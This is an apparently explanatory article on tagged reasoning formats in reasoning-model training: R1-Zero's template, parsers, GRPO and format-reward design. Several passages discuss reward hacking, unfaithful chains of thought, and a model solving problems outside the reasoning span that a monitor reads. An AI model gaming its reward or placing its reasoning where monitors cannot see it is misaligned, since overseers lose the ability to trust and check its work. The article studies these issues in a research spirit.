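# Tagged reasoning formats in reasoning-model training: structure, reward design and reading model thoughts

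## Reasoning models, chat templates and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning before it replies. It produces the reasoning and the reply as one continuous text, so a pair of tags or reserved symbols usually marks where the reasoning ends and the reply begins. This is called a tagged reasoning format. The format drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

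Engineers need the markers so that a chat application can pick out the text to display and a training program can pick out the text to grade. Safety researchers are also interested in the marked-off text because, if it records how the model reached its answer, readers can catch errors and deception that the answer alone would not reveal. Whether it does has to be tested empirically and depends a good deal on how the format works and what the training rewarded.

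### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". An English token usually covers three or four characters, and Qwen's vocabulary holds about 150,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, so each token depends on all the earlier ones and none of the later ones.

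Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the working and $a$ for the answer. Then

$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

and the same network, with the same weights, supplies both factors. There is no separate reasoning process that runs first and hands over a result. The reasoning span (the part of the output that the format marks as working) and the answer span (the part it marks as the reply) are regions of one sequence. The second factor allows the answer to depend on the working but does not force it to. A model could write $r$ and then give exactly the answer it would have given from $q$ alone.

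*What Is Reasoning*, an August 2026 essay by a software developer, similarly argues that reasoning traces "really are just text", which a program called a parser routes into a separate stream when it detects the right marker.

Writing out the reasoning can help a model because each intermediate result becomes input for the tokens that follow. Hanada (2026) gives a small example in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Five apples cost $15, and someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. In February 2025, ChatGPT put the price of an orange at $5 when the prompt told it to leave out the reasoning. When the prompt asked for the reasoning, it wrote that an apple costs $3, that six cost $18 and that $12 remains for two oranges, and correctly answered $6. One anecdote about an old model proves little, but it illustrates the mechanism.

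### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pre-training on a huge corpus, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A chat template turns a list of messages into one string and formats it as a dialogue using special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that the developers reserve for structure. An ordinary tag, by contrast, is a short label in angle brackets that the model writes with the same tokens as any other text.

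In an example conversation, the user writes "Hi there!", the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!" and the user asks "Can I ask a question?" One common template writes the first message as a special token that opens the turn, the word "user", a line break, the greeting and a special token that closes the turn. The assistant's message follows in the same format, with "assistant" in place of "user", and then comes the second user message. To get a reply, the software ends the string with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Without this ending, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

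Models are sensitive to these details. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A reasoning model's template also separates the thinking from the reply within the assistant's turn. In Qwen3, the turn contains a token that opens the thinking, the thinking itself, a token that closes it, and then the reply.

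Developers usually teach such a format through supervised fine-tuning. They collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs and train the model to make each token of the desired outputs more probable. This produces an instruction-tuned model. Distillation is a similar method in which the training signal comes from another, usually stronger, model. For reasoning models, the stronger model typically writes out solutions for the weaker one to imitate. DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had distilled from R1, the fuller successor to R1-Zero.

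The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that human-written solutions often omit the steps in which a solver reflects and checks, so a model trained to imitate them may never learn to do either. The developers trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right output. The model generates outputs, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Hanada derives the simplest version in two lines. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. The gradient of the expected reward $\bar R$ is

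$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

The factor with the logarithm is the same gradient used in supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates the outputs itself and each output's gradient is weighted by its reward.

Chatbot developers commonly get $R$ from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. For reasoning tasks, they prefer rewards that a program can compute, either by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer or by running generated code against a set of tests. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward of this kind and a format reward for using the tags.

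DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its better-known predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a value model, typically about as large as the model in training, to predict how much reward an unfinished output will earn. That prediction is the baseline against which PPO judges the actual reward. GRPO drops the value model and compares each output with its siblings instead:

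1. Sample a group of $G$ outputs for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, R1-Zero 16.
2. Score each output, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute an advantage for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of outputs with a negative one.

If 4 of 16 outputs are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a right output has more influence on the update when right outputs are rarer.

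When all 16 outputs earn the same reward, the formula becomes zero over zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in such a group zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards the group unless it contains at least one right and one wrong output. Either way, the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves.

When GRPO scores only the finished output, it gives every token in that output the same advantage. A reward that a script computes from only the last line of a tagged output therefore still changes the probability of everything before that line, including all of the reasoning.

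The update itself has a brake. Let $\rho$ be the ratio between a token's probability under the current parameters and its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

so that pushing $\rho$ past the limit in the favoured direction brings no further gain. Hanada mentions 20% as an example of such a limit in PPO. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold, because lower values can cut off the learning signal for many tokens. A second brake, the KL penalty, charges the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave it out to encourage exploration.

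Reinforcement learning maximizes the reward as the programmers wrote it, so a model can earn reward in ways they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. A common example, which Hanada repeats, is a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it detects no trash and could therefore do well by breaking its own camera. Language models have many opportunities to hack a learned reward model, because it assigns a score to any string of tokens, sensible or not. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It later used them to train R1 for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second stage.

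Checkable rewards leave a model less to exploit, but they check only the final answer, so a chain of bad steps that reaches the right number still earns full reward.

### Scratchpads, prompts and o1

The use of tags to separate a model's working from its answer predates R1-Zero. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" between opening and closing scratch tags, then give the answer after the closing tag. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad showed column addition: add 9 and 7, write 6, carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carry to get 8. The models learned this from worked examples through supervised training, without any reward.

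The scratchpad helped a lot on most tasks. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one kept improving as they got larger. Among fine-tuned models, the scratchpad raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. But with only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that traced programs line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that predicted the result directly.

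Nye and colleagues also read the scratchpads to find common errors and revised the format accordingly. They could do this easily because they had prescribed the algorithm and knew what each line should contain. Readers of a later model's free-form reasoning have no such reference to check it against.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked solutions into the prompt, and a large enough model imitated the style. They define a chain of thought as the series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to the final answer. Instead of tags, the phrase "The answer is" separated the reasoning from the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the solve rate of the largest models more than doubled, but models well below 100 billion parameters wrote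 fluent, illogical chains and did worse than they had without the worked solutions.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes scratchpads from chains of thought by describing a scratchpad as a managed workspace where later steps reuse stored results. This is a fair description of how people use them, but the two are mechanically alike, since the model conditions later tokens on earlier ones in both cases.

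In controls run by Wei and colleagues, a model that produced a row of dots instead of reasoning scored about the same as one that answered directly, and so did a model that gave its reasoning after the answer. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough on those problems; the content and position of the reasoning mattered. The researchers also checked 50 correct answers by hand and found sound reasoning behind all but two, which were correct by coincidence. They called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

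Tags soon returned, this time at the user's request. Anthropic's *Let Claude think*, a prompting guide online by May 2024, advised Claude users to ask for step-by-step thinking inside thinking tags and the result inside answer tags. Users could also write the opening tag themselves and let Claude continue from it, and a simple program could then extract the answer. The tags were ordinary text, and according to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering*, Claude had no canonical set of tags from its training. *Let Claude think* also warned that Claude could not think privately and return only the answer. Anthropic has since built thinking into its models, and its *Prompting best practices* lists several recent ones in which thinking is always on.

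OpenAI moved the practice from prompting into training with o1, which it announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought before responding. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

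Users never saw that chain of thought, only a model-written summary of it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison found it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not inspect. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model as reasons for hiding the text. It wrote that a hidden chain of thought would allow it to "read the mind" of the model if the text was faithful and legible. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reports what actually led to the answer. Legibility is a separate condition, the degree to which a reader can understand the text, whether or not it is true.

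### Four uses of a marked-off span

Once a format marks off the reasoning, developers can do four things with it, and they decide on each separately.

Developers can show a model's reasoning to the user. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone who runs the model can see its full reasoning. OpenAI showed o1 users a summary of the reasoning instead.

They can reward it, by letting the reward function read the reasoning span as well as the answer span.

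Developers can keep a model's reasoning in the context, so that the model conditions on it when the conversation continues, or they can delete it after each reply. Qwen recommends including the reasoning only in the final round of a conversation, except when the model is partway through a series of tool calls.

Readers can also treat the chain of thought as evidence about the model. This use may not require perfect faithfulness. Monitorability, a weaker property, is the degree to which a reader can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

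The choices are separate but affect one another, especially the second and the fourth. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, and concluded that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. It kept o1's chain of thought hidden partly because it did not want to show users an unaligned one. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward scored the entire output, including the reasoning.

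## The template: how tags divide one output into reasoning and answer

The base model behind R1-Zero had not learned where to stop reasoning and start its answer, so DeepSeek specified this in the prompt. It put every training question into the same template, which consisted of four sentences and two labels.

### The R1-Zero prompt, clause by clause

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the passage in full. It begins with "A conversation between User and Assistant", followed by a statement that the user asks a question and the assistant solves it. Chat models mark these roles with special tokens, but here the roles are only words, and the passage reads like the heading of a transcript. It describes the assistant in the third person and gives the model no orders, which probably suits a model that only continues text.

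In the template's next sentence, the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. The order matters because reasoning that came after the answer could not contribute to it. "In the mind" is figurative, since the model has to write the reasoning out.

The fourth sentence of the prompt specifies that the reasoning goes between opening and closing think tags, and the answer between opening and closing answer tags. The prompt's only example of the format follows, showing the whole layout with the placeholders "reasoning process here" and "answer here" between the tags.

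The prompt ends with a label for the user, the question and the label "Assistant:". The model then has to generate everything that follows, including the opening think tag. The software doesn't force it to use the tags, so DeepSeek also gave a format reward for using them.

### Why DeepSeek constrained only the structure

The template contains no advice on how to solve a problem. DeepSeek deliberately left it out to avoid "content-specific biases", such as requiring the model to reflect or promoting a particular strategy, and so to observe how the model developed during reinforcement learning. If the template had included an instruction to double-check, it would have been unclear whether any double-checking by the trained model came from the training or the prompt. R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and the model began to go back over its earlier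 steps, without instructions to do either.

This is a sensible control, but it rules out only the prompt as an explanation. The base model was trained on a huge amount of human text, which presumably includes people correcting themselves. The template is not entirely neutral either, because it prompts the model to produce a reasoning process.

The tags give a model a place to reason, but what it writes there depends on the training data and the reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025), made this clearer. They kept nearly all of R1-Zero's wording, renamed the think tags "thinking" tags and trained Qwen3 base models. When they trained only on open-ended requests, such as writing and casual conversation, the model tended to answer with superficial reasoning or none. Adding maths and science questions with checkable answers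 fixed much of this.

Zeng and colleagues also added to their template an instruction that DeepSeek would have avoided. They switch to addressing the model as "you" and tell it to summarise its thinking and clearly state its conclusion inside the answer tags. This constrains the content of the answer but leaves the reasoning free.

DeepSeek gave a separate reason for using tags, which is that explicitly delimiting the thought process makes the model easier to interpret and its reasoning easier to analyse. This is true in the limited sense that a program can collect a million reasoning spans without a human deciding where each one ends.

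DeepSeek also tried dividing the output more finely for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones. It prompted the model to write several tags, one for each reasoning step. The paper lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. It attributes the failure to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a network to evaluate partial solutions, and does not cite the tags as a cause.

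### An exact definition

To specify a template exactly, one has to state its delimiters (the tags or tokens that open and close a span), their order, how often each may occur, and whether the prompt or the model supplies the opening one. Let $O_r$ and $C_r$ be the delimiters that open and close the reasoning $r$, and let $O_a$ and $C_a$ do the same for the answer $a$. An output $y$ that follows R1-Zero's template has the form

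$$y = O_r\; r\; C_r\; O_a\; a\; C_a$$

with each delimiter appearing once and the model writing all four.

The "once" is an interpretation, since the template shows each tag a single time but does not forbid a second pair. In HTML, an author who wants to display a tag replaces its angle brackets with codes so that the browser does not act on it. Because the template has no such rule for quoting a tag, a program can be sure of recovering $r$ and $a$ only if neither contains a delimiter. If the closing think tag appears $k$ times, the reasoning might end at any of $k$ places.

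### Text tags and special tokens

A developer can write a delimiter as ordinary text or reserve a special token for it. Ordinary text needs no change to the vocabulary. A base model's training data includes many web pages with paired opening and closing tags, so the model can copy the pattern from a description in the prompt.

The drawback is that a text tag takes up several tokens, and not always the same ones. A tokenizer might split a closing think tag into a bracket with a slash, the word "think" and a final bracket, or it might merge the final bracket with the line break after it. A program therefore has to search the decoded text for the tag. If the program streams the output to a user, it may receive part of a tag and have to hold those characters back until more text shows whether they belong to a tag.

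A special token avoids this. In Qwen's sample code for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the closing think tag is token 151668, and the program only has to look for that number. Ending the reasoning also becomes a single prediction, which software can read, block or force. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, depends on special tokens for R1. Its R1 parser looks up both think tags in the vocabulary at startup and raises an error if either is missing.

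A newly reserved token does not appear in the pre-training text, so developers usually need examples to teach the model what it means. R1's training included such examples, but R1-Zero's did not.

### How R1 changed the layout

R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read because they mixed languages and often lacked formatting that made the answer stand out. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a "cold start", supervised fine-tuning on thousands of long worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning.

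The first version of the paper, from January 2025, defines the format of these solutions as a special token, the reasoning process, a special token again and then a summary. Compared with R1-Zero's template, the answer tags have gone. The answer span is whatever follows the reasoning:

$$y = O_r\; r\; C_r\; a$$

The contents of both spans changed as well. According to an appendix in a later version of the paper, DeepSeek made the data by sampling several solutions per question from R1-Zero and keeping those that had a correct final answer and passed filters for repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, then cleaned up the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question where needed. Human annotators had rewritten some reasoning in a conversational style as examples for a model to imitate, and people checked the results.

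DeepSeek wanted R1 to reason in the first person, beginning by understanding the problem and then including reflection and verification. It had kept these instructions about content out of R1-Zero's template. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, whereas R1 more often writes "I". In the appendix, DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to make a better product, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It also concedes that such patterns may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes R1's vivid style to heuristics it engineered.

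This matters to anyone who reads R1's reasoning as evidence, because when R1 rechecks a step in a chatty first-person voice, it may be imitating text that annotators and DeepSeek-V3 polished. R1-Zero's rechecking came from pre-training and reinforcement learning. The mixture behind R1's behaviour is hard to establish from outside. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a long study of the model's reasoning, that the composition of the cold-start data remained unknown.

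R1-Zero's answer span gave only the final answer, so for the cold-start data DeepSeek had another model write a summary with a fuller solution, based on the reasoning. The prompt required that model to stay faithful to the reasoning and add no new steps or conclusions. The answer span in the cold-start data was therefore an account of the reasoning span. Later training did not necessarily preserve that relationship, since a reward for a correct final answer does not depend on it.

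### Who writes the opening tag

After releasing R1, DeepSeek found that the model sometimes skipped its reasoning. DeepSeek's *Update README.md*, an addition to the instructions for running R1, reported that for certain queries the model wrote an opening think tag, a blank line and a closing think tag, and that this could hurt its performance. The training data may have contributed, because the fine-tuning round after the first stage of reinforcement learning included simple queries such as "hello" with no chain of thought in the response.

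DeepSeek's remedy was to force every response to begin with an opening think tag and a line break. Software usually does this by putting both at the end of the prompt, which is called prefilling, so the model starts generating inside the reasoning span.

Prefilling does not guarantee any reasoning, because the model can still close the span at once. It probably helps because it takes the model off the exact token sequence it learned for skipping reasoning. The empty pattern contains a double line break, which many tokenizers store as a single token, so a prefilled tag followed by a single line break no longer matches it.

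Qwen does the same for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a model that has only a thinking mode. Its template supplies the opening tag, and Qwen warns users that it is normal to see a closing tag without an opening one. In the notation above, $O_r$ has moved from the output to the prompt, and the model writes only

$$y = r\; C_r\; a$$

This change breaks any program that looks for a complete pair of tags in the output. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, some models in the GLM family omit the opening tag, and vLLM's parser for them then returns an empty reasoning field even though the model has reasoned. Similarly, a format reward that requires both tags in the output would give every prefilled response a zero.

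Software for running models now has to handle each template's convention. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, distinguishes between parsers that treat the output as reasoning from the first token and parsers that do so only after an opening tag. The delimiters also vary. The guide lists one parser for the Kimi models that looks for the word "think" between small triangles, and a parser for MiniMax M3 that looks for think tags with the prefix "mm".

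| Template | Who writes the opening delimiter | What ends the reasoning | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | The model | Closing think tag | The text between the answer tags |
| Zeng and colleagues | The model | Closing thinking tag | The text between the answer tags, with a summary of the reasoning |
| R1, as first described | The model | Special token | Everything after it, written as a summary |
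| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | The prompt | Closing think tag | Everything after it |

### One sum in three layouts

DeepSeek used the question "How much is 5+4?" as an example when preparing cold-start data for simple sums. In R1-Zero's template, the four sentences would come first, followed by the user's label, the question and the assistant's label. A compliant output would have a line of working, such as "5 plus 4 is 9", between opening and closing think tags, then the figure 9 between opening and closing answer tags.

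DeepSeek's own example shows the R1 layout. The text between the think tags sets out the task of adding 5 and 4, starts at 5 and reaches 9. The text after the closing tag restates the problem, repeats the working as two numbered steps ("start with 5" and "add 4") and puts 9 in a box.

If the opening tag were prefilled, the same output would begin with "I need to add". Someone reading only the generated text would not know that it was reasoning until they reached the closing tag.

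### Hard outputs and two parsers

Studies of model reasoning usually start from the text a parser returns, so the parser's mistakes become part of the data. All sensible parsers agree on well-formed outputs, but two published parsers make opposite choices on malformed ones.

vLLM's parser for the Qwen3 models cuts the output at the first closing think tag. If there is none, it assumes that the output was too long and got cut off, and returns everything as reasoning. Qwen's sample code cuts after the last closing think tag. If there is none, it returns everything as the answer. The table calls them the first-tag and last-tag parsers and gives their results for variations on the sum, plus two outputs in which the model quotes a tag while explaining it. It assumes that thinking is on, that the parser receives the finished output and that a quoted closing tag is the same token as a real one.

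| Output | First-tag parser (vLLM) | Last-tag parser (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Working and answer with no closing think tag | All reasoning, no answer | No reasoning, all answer |
| Length limit reached during the working | All reasoning, no answer | No reasoning, the fragment as the answer |
| Two answer blocks, the first with 8 and the second with 9 | Both blocks as the answer, tags included | The same |
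| Working written after the closing think tag | The working and the 9 as the answer | The same |
| Closing think tag quoted in the reasoning | Answer starts halfway through the reasoning | Correct |
| Closing think tag quoted in the answer | Correct | Start of the answer counted as reasoning |

Neither parser can distinguish a forgotten tag from a length cut-off. The first-tag parser correctly returns no answer after a cut-off, since the model never reached one, but it also hides a good answer when the model only forgot the tag. The last-tag parser shows that answer along with all the working, but after a cut-off it might present "Starting with 5, if I add" as the reply. On a harder problem, the fragment could contain the right number by luck, and a lenient grader might accept it.

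The software that generates the text records whether the model ended its output or reached the limit, so a parser could tell the two cases apart, but neither of these parsers checks. Cut-offs are a practical concern for models that reason at length. DeepSeek capped R1's benchmark outputs at 32,768 tokens, and Qwen recommends the same length for most queries but 81,920 tokens for difficult competition problems.

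vLLM's parser makes two exceptions to its rule about missing tags. If the user has switched thinking off, it returns everything as the answer. And since some Qwen3.5 models start a tool call (a request to run an outside program) without first closing the reasoning, it accepts the start of a tool call as the end of the reasoning.

Neither parser looks for answer tags, so neither can choose between the two answer blocks. R1-Zero's template needs a second program to extract the answer. A program that takes the first block gets 8, and one that takes the last gets 9. A careless search pattern that matches from the first opening answer tag to the last closing one returns both numbers with two stray tags between them. A strict program would reject the output, which is arguably what the template implies.

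Solution steps in the answer span are a different case, because both parsers split the output correctly. The tags mark only where text appears, not what it does. R1's summaries include solution steps by design, as do the summaries Zeng and colleagues asked for. But a model can also leave its reasoning span empty and solve the problem after the closing tag, and someone who monitors only the reasoning span would miss all of those steps.

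Quoted tags are the rarest case and the hardest to parse. They come up when someone, such as a developer working on chat templates, asks a model to explain think tags. No fixed rule about closing tags handles every such output, because splitting at the first closing tag fails when the reasoning quotes one, and splitting at the last fails when the answer does.

A quoted opening tag can cause a worse parsing error. Older Qwen3 models write their own opening tag, so vLLM's parser first deletes everything up to and including the first one it finds. If the prompt has already supplied the opening tag, and the model closes its reasoning and then mentions an opening think tag in its answer, the parser deletes the reasoning, the closing tag and the start of the answer. It finds no closing tag in the remaining text, so it returns that text as reasoning and returns no answer.

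Special tokens could in principle let a parser distinguish a quoted closing tag from the real one. The model could spell the quoted tag in ordinary tokens and reserve the special token for ending its reasoning, and the parser could check token IDs. Qwen's sample code checks them. vLLM's Qwen3 parser does too when it streams an output, but it searches the decoded text when it receives the output whole. If a model spelled out a closing tag in ordinary tokens in the middle of its reasoning, vLLM would keep the reasoning intact in streaming mode and cut it short otherwise.

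## Format rewards: paying the model for using the tags

DeepSeek's format reward scored R1-Zero on whether it used the tags as prescribed, regardless of the text inside them. A short script can compute such a reward by searching the output for the tags.

Let $f$ be 1 if an output follows the template and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Developers have combined $f$ and $c$ into a reward in several ways, which differ most in how they treat a correct answer in the wrong format. This difference matters early in training, before the model uses the tags reliably.

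### Sums, penalties and gates

R1-Zero's reward is a plain sum:

$$R = c + f$$

*DeepSeek-R1* specifies that the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight. Its description of the format reward mentions the think tags but not the answer tags. For maths, the accuracy check can look for the answer in a box instead of in answer tags. When DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests, it kept the format reward and added it to the score from a learned reward model.

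Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used penalties as well as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles where it must work out from the characters' statements which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The format score is +1 if the format is right and −1 if not. The answer score is +2 for a full match, −1.5 for an answer that partly mismatches the solution, and −2 for one that is missing or the script cannot parse.

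The script compares the answer with the solution only if the format is valid. An output with broken tags therefore presumably scores −3 (−1 plus −2), even if it identifies every knight correctly. A correctly tagged output scores −0.5 if its answer is wrong and 3 if it is right.

Partial credit is gentler. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, trained a model on logic problems with two format rewards adapted from Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of R1. The first gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once:

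$$f_{\text{tags}} = 0.25 \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[n_k = 1]$$

where $n_k$ is the number of times tag $k$ occurs. A model that writes only some of the tags already earns more than one that writes none, so it can learn the format in stages. But the function ignores order and content. Four tags in a row with nothing between them earn the full 1.0, while an output with a second answer block drops to 0.5, because both answer tags now occur twice.

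The second function searches for the whole layout and returns the fraction of the output's characters inside the match, so stray text before or after the tags lowers the score. It allows at most one whitespace character between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag, so an output with a blank line there scores zero on this function but still gets the full score from the first. Zhao and colleagues gave each function a weight of 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer.

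Other designs use the format as a gate, so that an output with broken tags earns nothing however good its answer is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, trained models that alternate between thinking and searching a document collection. Their outcome reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 + 0.9\,F_1 & \text{if the format is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $F_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. They also score the individual search steps, but not in malformed outputs, because a program can't reliably tell where one step ends and the next begins.

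Mistral used the same reward weights for its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), a response has to start with an opening think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. After the reasoning, a maths response also needs its final answer in a box, and a code response needs at least one code block. A response that fails any of these requirements gets 0 and isn't graded further. Otherwise it gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct or the code passes all the tests.

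Mistral made two smaller adjustments to this total. A length penalty grows from 0 to 0.1 as the response approaches the maximum length:

$$R_{\text{length}} = -0.1 \cdot \frac{|y| - l_{\max} + l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}} \quad \text{for } l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le l_{\max}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response and $l_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the warning zone before the limit $l_{\max}$. The response also gains 0.1, the same reward as for a correct format, if a classifier finds that the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language.

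Models that process images use similar schemes. *Mags-RL* (2026) multiplies the answer reward by a format indicator:

$$r_{\text{ans}} = f_{\text{ans}} \cdot \max\big(\mathbf{1}[a = a^*],\; 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[g \ge 0.7]\big)$$

where $f_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the answer tags appear in the right order, $a^*$ is the reference answer and $g$ is a score from a GPT model, so that a near miss can earn half credit. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies several scores for the reasoning and the answer, then adds the format reward separately with weight $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the product. The paper states that a lucky guess without the required reasoning loses its entire reward. By the paper's own formula, such an output would still keep the $1-\alpha$ for its format.

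### Four outputs scored under GRPO

GRPO compares each output with the others for the same question, so the effect of a format reward depends on the other outputs in the group. Suppose a group has four outputs, one correct and tagged, one wrong but tagged, one correct but untagged, and one wrong and untagged. Suppose also that the accuracy check can find an answer outside the tags, for instance in a box.

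With equal weights, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, which gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Using the tags earns the same reward as solving the problem, so the wrong tagged output ties with the correct untagged one and the update favours neither.

The table gives the reward for each output under four of the designs, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. Xie and colleagues trained with REINFORCE++, not GRPO, so the advantages in their row are only what GRPO would compute from their scores. The Magistral row also applies to LeTS if the $F_1$ score is 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones.

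| Reward | Correct, tagged | Wrong, tagged | Correct, untagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, equal weights | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 (+1.58) | −0.5 (+0.15) | −3 (−0.86) | −3 (−0.86) |
| *Magistral* | 1 (+1.72) | 0.1 (−0.42) | 0 (−0.65) | 0 (−0.65) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.1 (+1.09) | 0.1 (−0.90) | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.09) |

Xie and colleagues' scores break the tie in favour of the wrong tagged output. It gets a small positive advantage, so the update makes it slightly more probable. The correct untagged output does as badly as the worst in the group, because the script checks the format first and doesn't grade untagged answers. If it graded those answers too, the correct untagged output would score 1 instead of −3, and its advantage would be +0.37, compared with −0.37 for the wrong tagged one.

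The last row shows the opposite preference. Format has a total weight of only 0.1, so a correct answer without tags earns a clearly higher reward than a wrong answer with them.

These differences disappear once the model has learned the format. Suppose every output in a group follows the template, so that $r_i = c_i + 1$ for all $i$. The mean rises by 1 as well, and the standard deviation does not change:

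$$A_i = \frac{(c_i + 1) - (\mathrm{mean}(c) + 1)}{\mathrm{std}(c)} = \frac{c_i - \mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

The format term cancels out. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also makes no difference, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. A group of four tagged outputs with one correct answer therefore gets advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 in every row of the table, although the raw rewards for correct and incorrect outputs are 2 and 1 in the first row and 3 and −0.5 in the second.

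The format reward still has an effect if the model omits the tags. If 16 outputs are all correct but one lacks tags, the equal-weight rewards are fifteen 2s and one 1. The untagged output then gets an advantage of −3.87, which strongly pushes the model back towards the template.

The same arithmetic means that even a small format weight can have a large effect. Suppose all four outputs are wrong and only one has the tags. Under Zhao and colleagues' weights, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1.73 and three times −0.58, the same values a format reward of 1 would give. On questions the model always or never solves, format differences supply the whole training signal, whatever their weight.

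Mistral's training mostly avoids this. It subtracts each group's mean reward but divides by a standard deviation computed over a larger batch of outputs. A group whose rewards differ by 0.1 therefore has much less influence than one whose rewards differ by 1.

### How a model earned the reward without reasoning

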